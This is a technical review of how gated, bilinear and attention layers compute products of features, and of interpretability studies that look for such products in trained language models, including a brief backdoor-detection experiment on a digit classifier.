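Yann Dauphin and colleagues introduced GLUs in 2017 for convolutional language models, with the sigmoid function as σ. Noam Shazeer's 2020 paper *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* tried other gate functions in transformers. ReGLU uses ReLU, GEGLU uses GELU, and SwiGLU uses SiLU, which is z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A bilinear layer leaves σ out, so if w reads the feature x and v reads the feature y, the unit outputs xy.

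With a ReLU gate, the product takes two units:

x · ReLU(y) − x · ReLU(−y) = xy.

The ReLU gates receive y and −y, so only one of the two units is on at a time. The same formula holds with SiLU or GELU. For x = 3 and y = 5, SiLU(5) is about 4.967 and SiLU(−5) is about −0.033. Their difference is exactly 5, and multiplying it by x gives 15. With the sigmoid gate of the original GLU, the two units instead give x · tanh(y/2), the same approximate product that a pair of attention heads computes.

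Ungated neurons can also multiply exactly if they square the output of the ReLU, because

ReLU(u)² + ReLU(−u)² = u².

Two such neurons compute a square, so four compute xy through the squaring identity.

A gated unit has three weight vectors and an ordinary neuron has two, so for a fair comparison with the same number of weights, the gated layer should have a third fewer units. The following figures are for a 512-dimensional residual stream and an MLP layer with about 2.1 million weights, enough for 2,048 ordinary neurons.

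| Type of layer | Hidden units per product | Error | Separate products per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 18 | Up to 0.01 for inputs from −1 to 1 | About 110 |
| GELU | 4 | Small if the inputs are small | 512 |
| Squared ReLU | 4 | None | 512 |
| ReGLU, GEGLU or SwiGLU | 2 | None | 682 |
| Bilinear | 1 | None | 1,365 |

Apart from rounding, the exact constructions work for inputs of any size, whereas a ReLU network fails outside the range it was fitted to. However, these formulas show only what the layers can do, and training won't necessarily produce pairs of units with opposite gates. A single SwiGLU unit can also be useful on its own as a soft switch, because x · SiLU(y) is close to xy for large positive y and close to zero for large negative y.

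### Reading products from the weights

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, argued that bilinear layers are much easier to analyse than ordinary MLP layers, because linear operations and a three-dimensional array of numbers describe them completely. For each output and each pair of inputs, the array contains the weight of that pair's product in that output.

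In practice, researchers usually look at one output direction at a time, such as the direction that raises a particular logit. A single bilinear unit computes

(w · h)(v · h) = hᵀ(wvᵀ)h.

The matrix Q is the sum of the units' matrices wvᵀ, each multiplied by the amount its unit writes along the chosen direction. The layer's output along that direction is hᵀQh. Pearce and colleagues call Q the interaction matrix. Any Q can be made symmetric without changing the output by replacing the (i, j) and (j, i) entries with their average, because both entries multiply the same product of inputs.

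If h is a sum of features, x₁φ₁ + x₂φ₂ + …, the coefficient of x₁x₂ in the output is 2φ₁ᵀQφ₂, which is also the mixed difference when both features go from 0 to 1. It stays the same whatever other features are active, as long as normalisation does not rescale h. In a ReLU layer, the mixed difference can depend on any other feature that affects whether a neuron is on.

A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors e₁, e₂, … and real eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, so the output becomes

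hᵀQh = λ₁(e₁ · h)² + λ₂(e₂ · h)² + …

Each eigenvector is an input pattern. The layer measures how strongly the input matches the pattern, squares the result, and adds or subtracts it depending on the sign of the eigenvalue.

For the product xy, the interaction matrix has the rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue ½, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −½. The formula therefore gives

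xy = ½((x + y)/√2)² − ½((x − y)/√2)²,

which is the squaring identity again. In general, the two eigenvalues of a single unit are (w · v + |w||v|)/2 and (w · v − |w||v|)/2. A unit that multiplies two perpendicular readouts always has a pair of eigenvalues with equal size and opposite signs. A unit that squares one readout has a single non-zero eigenvalue. The eigenvalues can therefore show whether a layer multiplies two different quantities or squares one.

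Without biases, a bilinear layer gives the same output for h and −h, and it cannot pass on a single feature unchanged. Biases remove both restrictions, because (w · h + b)(v · h + c) also contains the linear terms c(w · h) and b(v · h). Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models because omitting them did not harm performance.

### Eigenvectors of image classifiers

Pearce and colleagues first tested the method on networks with one bilinear layer, which they trained to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. They used each class's logit as the output direction and converted the eigenvectors into images.

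For the digit 5, the two largest positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different places, and the next two respond to the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors mostly respond to strokes that suggest another digit, such as an upward curve at the top right. Most eigenvalues are close to zero, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors for each digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors were similar across training runs, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9.

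The eigenvectors looked this clean only when Pearce and colleagues added noise to the training images. Without noise, some eigenvectors focused on pixels near the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting. The researchers used this overfitting to test whether the eigenvectors affect the network's answers. They computed patterns from the eigenvectors alone, without running the network, and added them to the images. These patterns reduced accuracy more than scrambled versions did, and made the network choose the intended wrong digit more often. Patterns confined to the edge pixels also worked on a network trained without noise.

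In another test, the researchers knew the correct answer in advance. They trained a bilinear network to label an image "true" if it resembled a particular picture of a 1, or the same picture with light and dark reversed. The interaction matrix had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector matched the target picture. This task suits the method unusually well because a single squared readout gives the same value for a pattern and its opposite.

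### How "not" reverses a prediction

The circuit that reverses sentiment is in a six-layer transformer with bilinear MLP layers and about 33 million parameters. Pearce and colleagues trained it on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. To find its features, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large set. They then calculated from the weights how strongly each pair of input features drives each output feature.

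Layer 4 has two output features that respond to negations such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". One makes words like "good", "safe" and "nice" more likely to come next, and the other does the same for "bad", "hurt" and "sad". The two features point in almost exactly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.975. The circuit reverses the sentiment of the word the model is about to predict. If the story so far makes "bad" likely, the word "not" shifts the prediction towards "good".

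The feature that favours "good" depends mainly on products between negation features and features that favour negative words. Neither kind has much effect alone. A feature that favours positive words interacts with negation in the opposite direction. These interactions are far larger than typical interactions between two features, which have a standard deviation of 0.004.

Pearce and colleagues compare the pattern to an AND gate. The comparison is exact for on/off inputs. For graded inputs, AND has several versions, and a bilinear layer computes the product because it has no thresholds.

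The interaction matrix for this feature has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative eigenvalue, −0.66, which is nearly the pattern of the xy example. If these were its only nonzero eigenvalues, the matrix would compute the product of two almost perpendicular readouts, with a cosine of about −0.03 between them.

The two eigenvectors explain only part of the feature's behavior. Their estimate has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature is active, which corresponds to 44% and 58% of the variance. Pearce and colleagues say that they cherry-picked this circuit, and they report no experiment that removes it from the model to see whether predictions after "not" get worse. The example shows that a trained language model can contain a nearly pure product of two groups of features, but not how common such products are.

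The evidence on other features is broader but less specific. Pearce and colleagues approximated the output features of this model and of two larger models trained on web text, with 162 million and 335 million parameters. On inputs where a feature was active, the approximation from one eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the feature's actual activation. With two eigenvectors, the correlation was above 0.75 for most features.

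These figures depend heavily on the sparse autoencoder. In one layer of the largest model, training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation for two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The layer's products can therefore look much simpler with one autoencoder than with another that reconstructs the activations almost equally well.

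### Comparing networks by their products

Interaction matrices also make it possible to check whether two networks compute the same function. Comparing the raw weights doesn't work, because different weights can give the same products. A unit that computes x times y has an unsymmetrised matrix with the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and a unit that computes y times x has one with the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). The cosine similarity of these matrices is 0 even though the units compute the same function, and it becomes 1 after both matrices are symmetrised.

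*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to networks with several layers. Its measure, tensor similarity, equals the agreement between two networks' outputs averaged over random Gaussian inputs, but can be computed from the weights alone. It also covers a relative of linear attention that replaces the softmax with the entry-by-entry product of two sets of scores. A stack of such layers computes a polynomial whose degree grows exponentially with depth, so the method works through the layers one at a time instead of writing out all the coefficients.

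The researchers tested it on a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger is present. They trained a network to read house numbers, then continued training it after adding a small black diamond to 10% of the images and labelling all of those 9. It then answered 9 for 96% of images with the diamond, and its test accuracy on ordinary images was 81%. For each measure, they split versions of the network into those from before the change and those from after it, then subtracted the average similarity between the two groups from the average similarity within each group.

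| Measure of similarity | Gap |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |

Tensor similarity detected the change without the trigger and pointed to the affected answer. But it needs an earlier version of the network to compare against, and it doesn't reveal what the trigger is. Gaussian inputs also differ from the activations that real data produces, so two networks can get a low score because of differences that never matter in practice.

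Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used the method to study grokking in a single bilinear layer trained on modular addition. They found that the layer's function kept changing after its accuracy on new pairs had jumped to 100%. The frequencies it used became stable only near the end of training.

### Effects on learning and extrapolation

Built-in multiplication may also affect how training organises a network. Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, trained networks to compute the sum of two products,

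pᵀAq + qᵀBr,

where p, q and r are parts of the input and A and B are fixed matrices. They then tried to remove the product of p and q without damaging the product of q and r. In the bilinear network, they could delete units until nearly all of the unwanted product was gone and still keep more than 90% of the other product's accuracy. In the ReLU network, both products deteriorated together.

Most of the bilinear units read only p and q, read only q and r, or were unused, while most ReLU neurons read all three. This separation results from training, since a ReLU network could also give each product its own group of neurons. Nema and colleagues derive equations for an idealised training process, with squared loss and small initial weights, in which the independent components of an interaction matrix grow without affecting one another.

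Part of the difference may come from how well the networks learned the task, since a network that has learned a product poorly may be hard to edit for that reason alone. In a simpler experiment with two products, the bilinear, SwiGLU and GEGLU networks reached the correct strength for the product they had to keep, but networks with ReLU, tanh or sigmoid neurons reached only about half that strength.

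Nema and colleagues also tested whether errors build up when a network's output becomes its next input. In one task, the network used an object's current orientation and angular velocity to predict how the orientation would change. The equations for this are sums of products. Over 200 steps, networks with multiplicative units kept the orientation vector close to its correct length of 1, while the other networks drifted or became unstable.

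Another of their extrapolation tests provides weaker evidence about multiplication. The networks learned to move one step round a cycle of 400 states, and the researchers used the predicted probabilities to calculate the result of many steps. The bilinear network stayed accurate for about 80 steps and the ReLU network for fewer than 10. But moving to the next state requires no product, and small probabilities of wrong states add up with every step, so the test mostly measures how confident the one-step predictions are.

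Their interpretation of modular addition is also doubtful, because using few frequencies is not a sign of memorisation. They find that a bilinear network spreads its computation over more frequencies than a ReLU network, and conclude that the ReLU network memorises a few isolated frequencies. But the transformers that Nanda and colleagues studied used only three to five key frequencies and were almost perfectly accurate on new pairs of numbers.

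### The cost of leaving out the gate's nonlinearity

Few developers would use bilinear layers if they performed much worse than other layers, even if they were easy to analyse. Pearce and colleagues report that Shazeer found them better than ordinary ReLU layers in language models and almost as good as SwiGLU. Their own comparison includes ReGLU and SwiGLU but not ordinary ReLU layers. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (Abohwo and Mosen, 2025) makes a similar comparison with a smaller, four-layer model. Both groups used TinyStories.

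| Final loss | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues, same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Pearce and colleagues, same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |
| Abohwo and Mosen, same amount of data | 1.907 | 1.902 | 1.904 |

In Pearce and colleagues' experiment, the SwiGLU model reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less data. Bilinear layers need less computation per step, so this advantage almost disappeared when all models trained for the same amount of time. The researchers note that a faster implementation of the gated layers could restore SwiGLU's advantage.

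*Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (Riggs, 2026) tested larger models, with 500 million parameters, and also replaced the softmax in attention. The modified model needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. Because of several caveats, Riggs's estimate ranges from 15% worse to 10% better. These results suggest that the performance penalty is modest for small models, but they do not establish that it stays modest at the scale of leading language models.

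### What a nonlinear gate changes

The main objection to weight-based analysis is that most deployed models are not bilinear. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their method therefore excludes most state-of-the-art architectures. SwiGLU looks very similar to a bilinear layer, but because its gate is nonlinear, the interaction matrix no longer describes the layer completely.

Breslow (2026), in *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention*, explains which properties a bilinear unit loses when a nonlinear function is applied to one of its two factors. The unit's output, (w · h)(v · h), is like an attention score whose query and key come from the same token. Attention compares them using a large matrix, while a bilinear unit uses the rank-1 matrix wvᵀ. Swapping w and v leaves the product unchanged, as does making w ten times smaller and v ten times larger. Once a nonlinear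 function acts on v · h alone, swapping the two vectors usually changes the output. With SiLU or GELU, rescaling them does too. Breslow's argument is mathematical and includes no experiments.

For example, the units x · SiLU(y) and (x/10) · SiLU(10y) have the same interaction matrix as xy. But when x = 1 and y = −1, the first unit outputs −0.27 and the second outputs almost zero, while xy is −1. An analyst who looked only at the interaction matrix could not tell the two units apart and would predict the wrong output for both.

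The matrix still describes part of what a SwiGLU unit does. Since SiLU(z) = z/2 + (z/2)tanh(z/2), the unit's output is

½(w · h)(v · h) + ½(w · h)(v · h) tanh(½ v · h).

The term without tanh is exactly half a bilinear unit. The tanh term is about 5% as large when v · h is ±0.1, 46% at ±1, and 96% at ±4. An interaction matrix is therefore a good guide to units whose gate inputs stay close to zero, but not to units that switch fully on and off. The two-unit construction for xy is exact because its tanh terms cancel.

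### Converting and approximating ordinary models

One way around the objection is to remove the nonlinearity from an existing model. Pearce and colleagues did this with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model with SwiGLU layers. They replaced SiLU with z/(1 + e^(−βz)), which is SiLU when β = 1 and z/2 when β = 0. They then trained the model on 400 million more tokens, lowering β steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 30% of this training and keeping it at 0 for the rest.

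The converted model's loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same extra training without the change, so it gave the correct next token a probability about 5% lower on average. The gap was still shrinking when training ended, and the researchers tried only one schedule, so a better result may be possible. But an analysis of the converted model applies to the original only if both compute their features in the same way, and comparing their losses does not test this. The conversion also leaves the softmax and normalisation in place.

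Abohwo and Mosen instead designed a gate function that keeps some nonlinearity but is meant to preserve the eigenvectors of a bilinear layer. For most inputs it is close to

z/(1 + |z|/2),

which is nearly linear around zero and levels off at −2 and 2. In image classifiers, the most important eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear network. The eigenvectors may therefore show what the network has learned, but they no longer account exactly for its output, because the gate compresses large values.

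The performance results are also less clear than Abohwo and Mosen suggest. On TinyStories, the new gate had the lowest loss, 1.9020, but ReGLU's was 1.9021. They claim that the new gate also ended with the lowest loss on handwritten digits, but they report 0.083 for the new gate, 0.073 for SwiGLU and 0.068 for GEGLU.

Another approach is to leave the language model unchanged and look for products in its activations. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) applies this approach to Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba. Each unit of the autoencoder multiplies two linear readouts of an activation vector h. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the products of all pairs of entries in h, rather than h itself as in an ordinary autoencoder. A vector of 1,024 entries has about a million such products, but the training method avoids writing them out.

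Combining several units gives another interaction matrix, whose main eigenvectors pick out a small subspace of the activations. In one such subspace, the first digits of years lie roughly on a circle, and in another, different uses of the word "new" form a triangle. Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 candidates and displayed the most interesting ones. Roughly half of the candidates showed some curved or otherwise nonlinear structure. Autoencoders trained from different random starting points were over 99% similar in the products they reconstructed, so the overall result does not depend much on the starting point.

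These products, however, belong to the autoencoder, not to the layers of Qwen3. The method can show that two quantities vary together in a way a linear description misses, but Qwen3 may have produced this pattern without multiplying them. Dooms and Gauderis leave it to future work to test causation by changing the activations along these patterns and observing the model's output.

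## Evidence from trained language models

Every attention head in a language model multiplies features, because an attention score is a dot product. In models trained on ordinary text, researchers have also found gates, conjunctions and lookup tables (sets of conjunctions that each trigger a stored answer). There is much less evidence that these models multiply two graded features and pass the product to later layers, partly because most experiments only switch features on and off.

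### Pairs of features in attention scores

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) decomposes attention scores in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller language models. It uses features from sparse autoencoders to write each score as a sum over pairs of a query feature and a key feature, plus terms for biases and autoencoder errors.

One of their prompts mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Two kinds of pairs help the model attend to the right token. "Mary" features in the query interact with "token after 'Mary'" features in the key, and features for the name of an aunt or uncle interact with each other. With invented numbers, the sum could look like this:

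| Query feature and strength | Key feature and strength | Weight of the pair | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary", 2 | Token after "Mary", 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Aunt or uncle's name, 1 | Aunt or uncle's name, 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| "Mary", 2 | Aunt or uncle's name, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Aunt or uncle's name, 1 | Token after "Mary", 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The score is 4. Doubling the "Mary" feature raises it to 7, and removing the "token after 'Mary'" feature lowers it to 1. Kamath and colleagues found no strong contributions from the mixed pairs in the last two rows, so the head must compare at least two independent properties.

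The products follow from the architecture, so an untrained model would have them too. Training determines which pairs of features have large weights and whether those pairs affect the model's answer.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues used a simpler prompt in which the model repeats the name "Sally" after "Aunt". They removed the key features for an aunt or uncle's name from the scores of selected heads, about 3% to 10% of the total. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". They suspect they had to change so many heads because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

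The products in the scores reach the residual stream only through the softmax, so they act more like a gate on the output. Another prompt asks in French for the opposite of "petit" (small). A few heads turn features for "small" into features for "large", and their scores depend on "opposite" features in the query. When the researchers suppressed these query features, the model began to predict "petit" and its synonyms. The "opposite" features therefore control whether the heads output the "large" features, much as "not" controls a prediction in the bilinear model's negation circuit.

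Heads can also compare two features. When asked whether a banana is yellow, the model uses what Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, which attend from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and discordance heads, which do so if they don't. In the concordance heads, the pair of yellow and banana features raises the attention score and the pair of red and banana features lowers it. The discordance heads have the opposite signs. Suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The heads' weights work like a lookup table of which properties belong together.

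### Varying both sides of a pair

Changing only the colour cannot show by itself that the colour's effect depends on the fruit. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) varied both the country and the cities while studying another head in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and state that all are in one country, although one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other cities.

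Luger and colleagues then computed query vectors for countries and key vectors for cities, and subtracted the average country query and the average city key. This step removes the additive part of the score. If a query is the average q plus a deviation a, and a key is the average k plus a deviation b, their dot product is

q · k + a · k + q · b + a · b.

The first three terms depend on at most one of the two names, so only a · b can make a country's effect depend on the city. The deviations had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 for a country and its own cities, and 0.01 for a country and cities in other countries. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a similarity of +0.17, so the head's query and key maps reverse the sign.

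This is good evidence that the head learned an interaction, but the interaction is between categories rather than graded quantities. The head reduces attention to matching pairs without necessarily measuring how strongly each feature is present. Luger and colleagues found that this mechanism explains only part of the head's behaviour on ordinary text. In one text about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the unrelated word "a", because an earlier head had written Zambian features there. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

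### Whether a few pairs are enough

The largest terms in an attention score may not account for the whole attention pattern. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary research update from Anthropic, describes an attempt to rebuild attention patterns from matched pairs of one query feature and one key feature. Each pair added the product of its two features to the score, and the researchers penalised models that used many features at once.

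Jermyn and colleagues could not find a version that was both accurate and sparse. In nearly all versions, only about 1,000 features contributed substantially, and adding more did not reduce the error. Most of the useful features responded to repeated patterns, some quite abstract, such as a recurring surname or a recurring syllable beginning with C or K. The researchers suspected that a reasonable number of one-dimensional pairs might be unable to reproduce real attention patterns, though they could not rule out problems with their training method. They planned to try pairs with several dimensions on each side. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* later identified low-rank subspaces of this kind for semantic categories and for binding, which links items that belong together.

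A single head may also be too small a unit to analyse. In another experiment, Jermyn and colleagues approximated an attention layer with features that could each use several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. A product that looks weak in each individual head could therefore be important in the whole layer.

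### When one token suppresses another

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* looked for rules that predict when features in the output of an attention head become active in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. A typical rule requires an earlier token with one feature and a current token with another. For example, one feature in the first layer becomes active at "then" if "If" came earlier. About 100 such rules described most features well, but the rules worked less well in later layers.

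These rules are conjunctions, partly because of how the researchers tested them. For each feature, they compared the 100 texts that activated it most strongly with 100 texts in which it was inactive. This leaves out most intermediate activations, the ones that could distinguish a conjunction from a graded product.

The researchers also found features that a third token can suppress. One feature becomes active at "com" after "://", as in a web address, but not if "twitter" also appears. The "twitter" token draws attention away from "://", and its own value reduces the output feature's activation.

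Suppose the useful token has a value of 1 and an exponentiated score of 8, and the other tokens have a value of 0 and exponentiated scores that sum to 2. If each distracting token has a value of −0.2 and an exponentiated score of 10, the output falls as follows:

| Distracting tokens | Attention to the useful token | Contribution of the distracting tokens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
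| 1 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.27 | −0.13 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0 |

Because of the softmax, a distracting token partially gates the useful token's effect as well as subtracting from the output. The useful token raises the output by 0.80 when there is no distracting token, but by only about 0.47 when there is one.

The experiments fit this account. When the researchers added one to four copies of a distracting token to the start of a text, the output feature weakened with each copy. Distracting tokens appeared in 5% to 25% of the texts that matched a rule. The share of features that have a distracting token is less clear, because the paper variously gives it as over a quarter, over a third and a majority. The search also considered only the highest-scoring pair for each feature.

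### Gated neurons in deployed models

A SwiGLU neuron computes x · SiLU(y), where x and y are linear readouts of the residual stream. If both readouts used the same direction, the neuron could respond to only one quantity. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the weight vectors of neurons in 12 language models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. In most neurons, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, so they can combine different quantities.

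Gerstner and Schütze also compared the reading directions with the direction in which each neuron writes. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of the neurons wrote in a direction similar to at least one they read, with a cosine similarity above 0.5 in size. In layers 7 to 11, the share was as high as half. More than 80% of these neurons were of a type called conditional enrichment, which reads x and writes more of it, while the gate reads something else. If such a neuron reads and writes in exactly the same direction, it changes x to about

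x · (1 + c · SiLU(y)),

where c depends on the size of the weights. The neuron thus amplifies x by a factor that depends on y. This is close to a graded product when y is large and positive, and to a closed gate when y is large and negative.

However, a neuron with perpendicular weights can still respond to only one feature. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons whose two readouts respond to the same feature, which they call double checking. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with (1, 1). If a feature lies along (1, 1) and has strength t, both readouts equal t and the neuron outputs t · SiLU(t), which is close to t² when t is large. The neuron then squares one feature instead of multiplying two. In OLMo-7B, both readouts of one neuron seem to respond to the prediction "well", which the neuron reinforces, for instance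 after "Oh".

Another neuron in OLMo-7B is a better candidate for a gate between different features. It promotes the word "when" in proportion to the presence of time-related words, unless "when" is already among the model's likely predictions. Gerstner and Schütze chose neurons they expected to be easy to interpret, all in the last few layers. They did not remove any neurons to test these interpretations.

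The gates can also take negative values. When y is slightly negative, SiLU(y) is negative, so the neuron's output has the same sign as the product xy, whereas a ReLU gate would output zero. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) tested whether language models use the negative range of SiLU and GELU. Setting only the negative inputs of certain neurons to zero sharply reduced performance on grammar tests and had less effect on other tasks. This shows that the negative range matters, but it doesn't show that those neurons use it to multiply.

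*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) suppressed large positive values of y, at the other end of the gate's range, in trained models of two sizes, and both performed worse. But this doesn't show that the models depend on the product, because an ordinary gate would also stop working without its largest values.

### How much of a model's behaviour depends on pairs

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured how well the sum of single features' effects predicts their combined effect. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer, removed random subsets of them, and measured how the language model's output changed, usually as a difference between two logits. They fitted an additive model, with one number for each feature, to 256 subsets and tested it on another 128. A second model also had a number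 for each pair of features.

The table shows the median share of the variance that the additive model missed, and the median fraction of that share that the pairs recovered. The last column is the product of the two medians, an estimate of how much of the total variance comes from pairs.

| Model and task | Layer | Missed by single features | Part of this recovered by pairs | Total from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
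| Mistral-7B, recalling facts | 8 | 26.6% | 44% | about 12% |
| Mistral-7B, recalling facts | 24 | 5.5% | 83% | about 5% |
| Gemma-3 4B, recalling facts | 9 | 17.2% | 69% | about 12% |
| Gemma-3 4B, recalling facts | 29 | 7.6% | 86% | about 7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, copying a name | 8 | 20.0% | 54% | about 11% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, copying a name | 27 | 25.6% | 78% | about 20% |

At the main layers that Ma and colleagues studied, single features left only about 1.5% to 8% of the variance unexplained. Interactions usually had a greater effect when the researchers removed features at an early layer, probably in part because the change then passed through more of the model's nonlinear steps.

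These percentages can make interactions look less important than they are. If an output is a pure conjunction of two features, and each feature is on half of the time, an additive model still explains two thirds of the variance, so pairs can account for at most a third. Compared with that third, the 20% for copying a name in Llama is large, and even 5% is not negligible.

The result also depends on which directions count as features. Ma and colleagues rotated the 16 features into other directions that spanned the same space and had the same total. In all 18 combinations of model and task, the effects of the original features were more additive than those of the rotated ones. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral, for example, single features left 2.2% of the variance unexplained with the original directions and 12.0% with the rotated ones.

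Adding features that were not already active produced stronger interactions. Ma and colleagues took 16 features that other researchers had used to improve Llama's answers on a multiple-choice test, and measured its accuracy with 1,024 combinations of them. The features' individual effects left 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained, and including pairwise interactions still left 39% unexplained. Accuracy depends only on whether the correct option ranks first, so small changes in the logits can change it suddenly.

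None of these figures shows how the model combines the features. The interactions could arise in any later MLP layer, attention head or normalisation step. Ma and colleagues also tried removing only half of each feature's strength in nine combinations of model and task. The effects became more additive in eight of them. This fits a product, because halving two changes halves their separate effects but quarters their interaction. But any smooth function behaves in much the same way for small changes, so the experiment does not show that the model computes a product.

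### Two accounts of addition

Addition is a useful test because language models seem to need interactions between the two numbers, as the modular addition models do. Two studies from 2025 describe different methods. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum, while another finds its last digit using features that act as entries in a lookup table. One of these features is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it supports answers that end in 5.

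*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark) studies GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. These models represent numbers partly as waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. According to the paper, attention heads bring the waves for the two numbers being added to the last position, MLP layers turn them into waves for the sum, and later layers use those to produce the answer. The paper compares this method to the Clock algorithm for modular addition.

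Neither study showed that a model multiplies internally. The lookup features are conjunctions of two digits. The waves for the sum require a non-additive step, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate it. A close match to the Clock formula would not be enough to show multiplication, because the logits of a modular addition model can fit that formula even when its ReLU neurons only approximate the products.

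The two methods are also compatible. A wave with a period of 2, 5 or 10 depends only on the last digit of the sum, so a table of the 100 pairs of digits could produce it exactly. For period 10, the entry for 6 and 9 would be cos(2π · 15/10) = −1. The wave with a period of 100 depends on all the digits and would need a much larger table or another method. Finding waves in a model's activations therefore does not rule out a lookup table. The studies also examined different models.

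Models may use another method to check a sum. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether 18 + 5 = 23. The concordance and discordance heads that check a banana's colour also responded to this question. The query at "23" contained features for numbers that are 5 apart, and these interacted with the key feature for "5". Replacing 5 with 6 changed the sign of the contributions to the heads' scores. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model first computed the sum and then compared it with 23.

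### Why products are hard to identify

Some methods for finding these circuits replace the part of the model that would do the multiplying. A transcoder is a network that learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, using features that are easier to interpret than neurons. Researchers use transcoders to build attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another on a given prompt. According to Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online interpretability journal, this method also freezes the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors. Each feature's activity is then a sum of its inputs, apart from the effect of a threshold. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used transcoders in a similar way.

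In such a graph, a feature for "6 and 9" can add the inputs from "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" and use a threshold to become active only if both are present. The original neurons could form this conjunction with gated products, with many shared ReLU units or over several layers, and the graph could look the same. To find out how the model forms it, researchers would have to examine the original weights and activations.

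The amount of interaction also depends on the choice of features. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* added a training penalty that encourages a single feature to dominate each neuron's input. The penalty reduced the measured interactions, but beyond a certain point it also made the features reconstruct the model's activations less accurately. A low interaction score may therefore partly reflect how the researchers trained the features.

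A large weight between two features can also be misleading, because it may result from superposition. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread) studies a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream. The researchers calculated the weight of every direct connection between the model's tokens, positions, features and outputs, including the pairs that determine attention scores. They obtained about 331 million weights from the model's 2.9 million parameters.

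One of these weights connects the token "IN" to the prediction "utions". It is the largest weight from "IN" to any output, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. The connection can only make predictions worse, and probably exists because the model has to store many connections in a small space. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the model's predictions raised the loss by only 0.01. A large weight for a pair of features is therefore not enough to show that the model uses their product. The two features must also occur together in real text, and their product must affect the output.

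Looking only at real examples can be misleading too. Luger and colleagues studied a head that connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The feature pairs in individual examples suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried each year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

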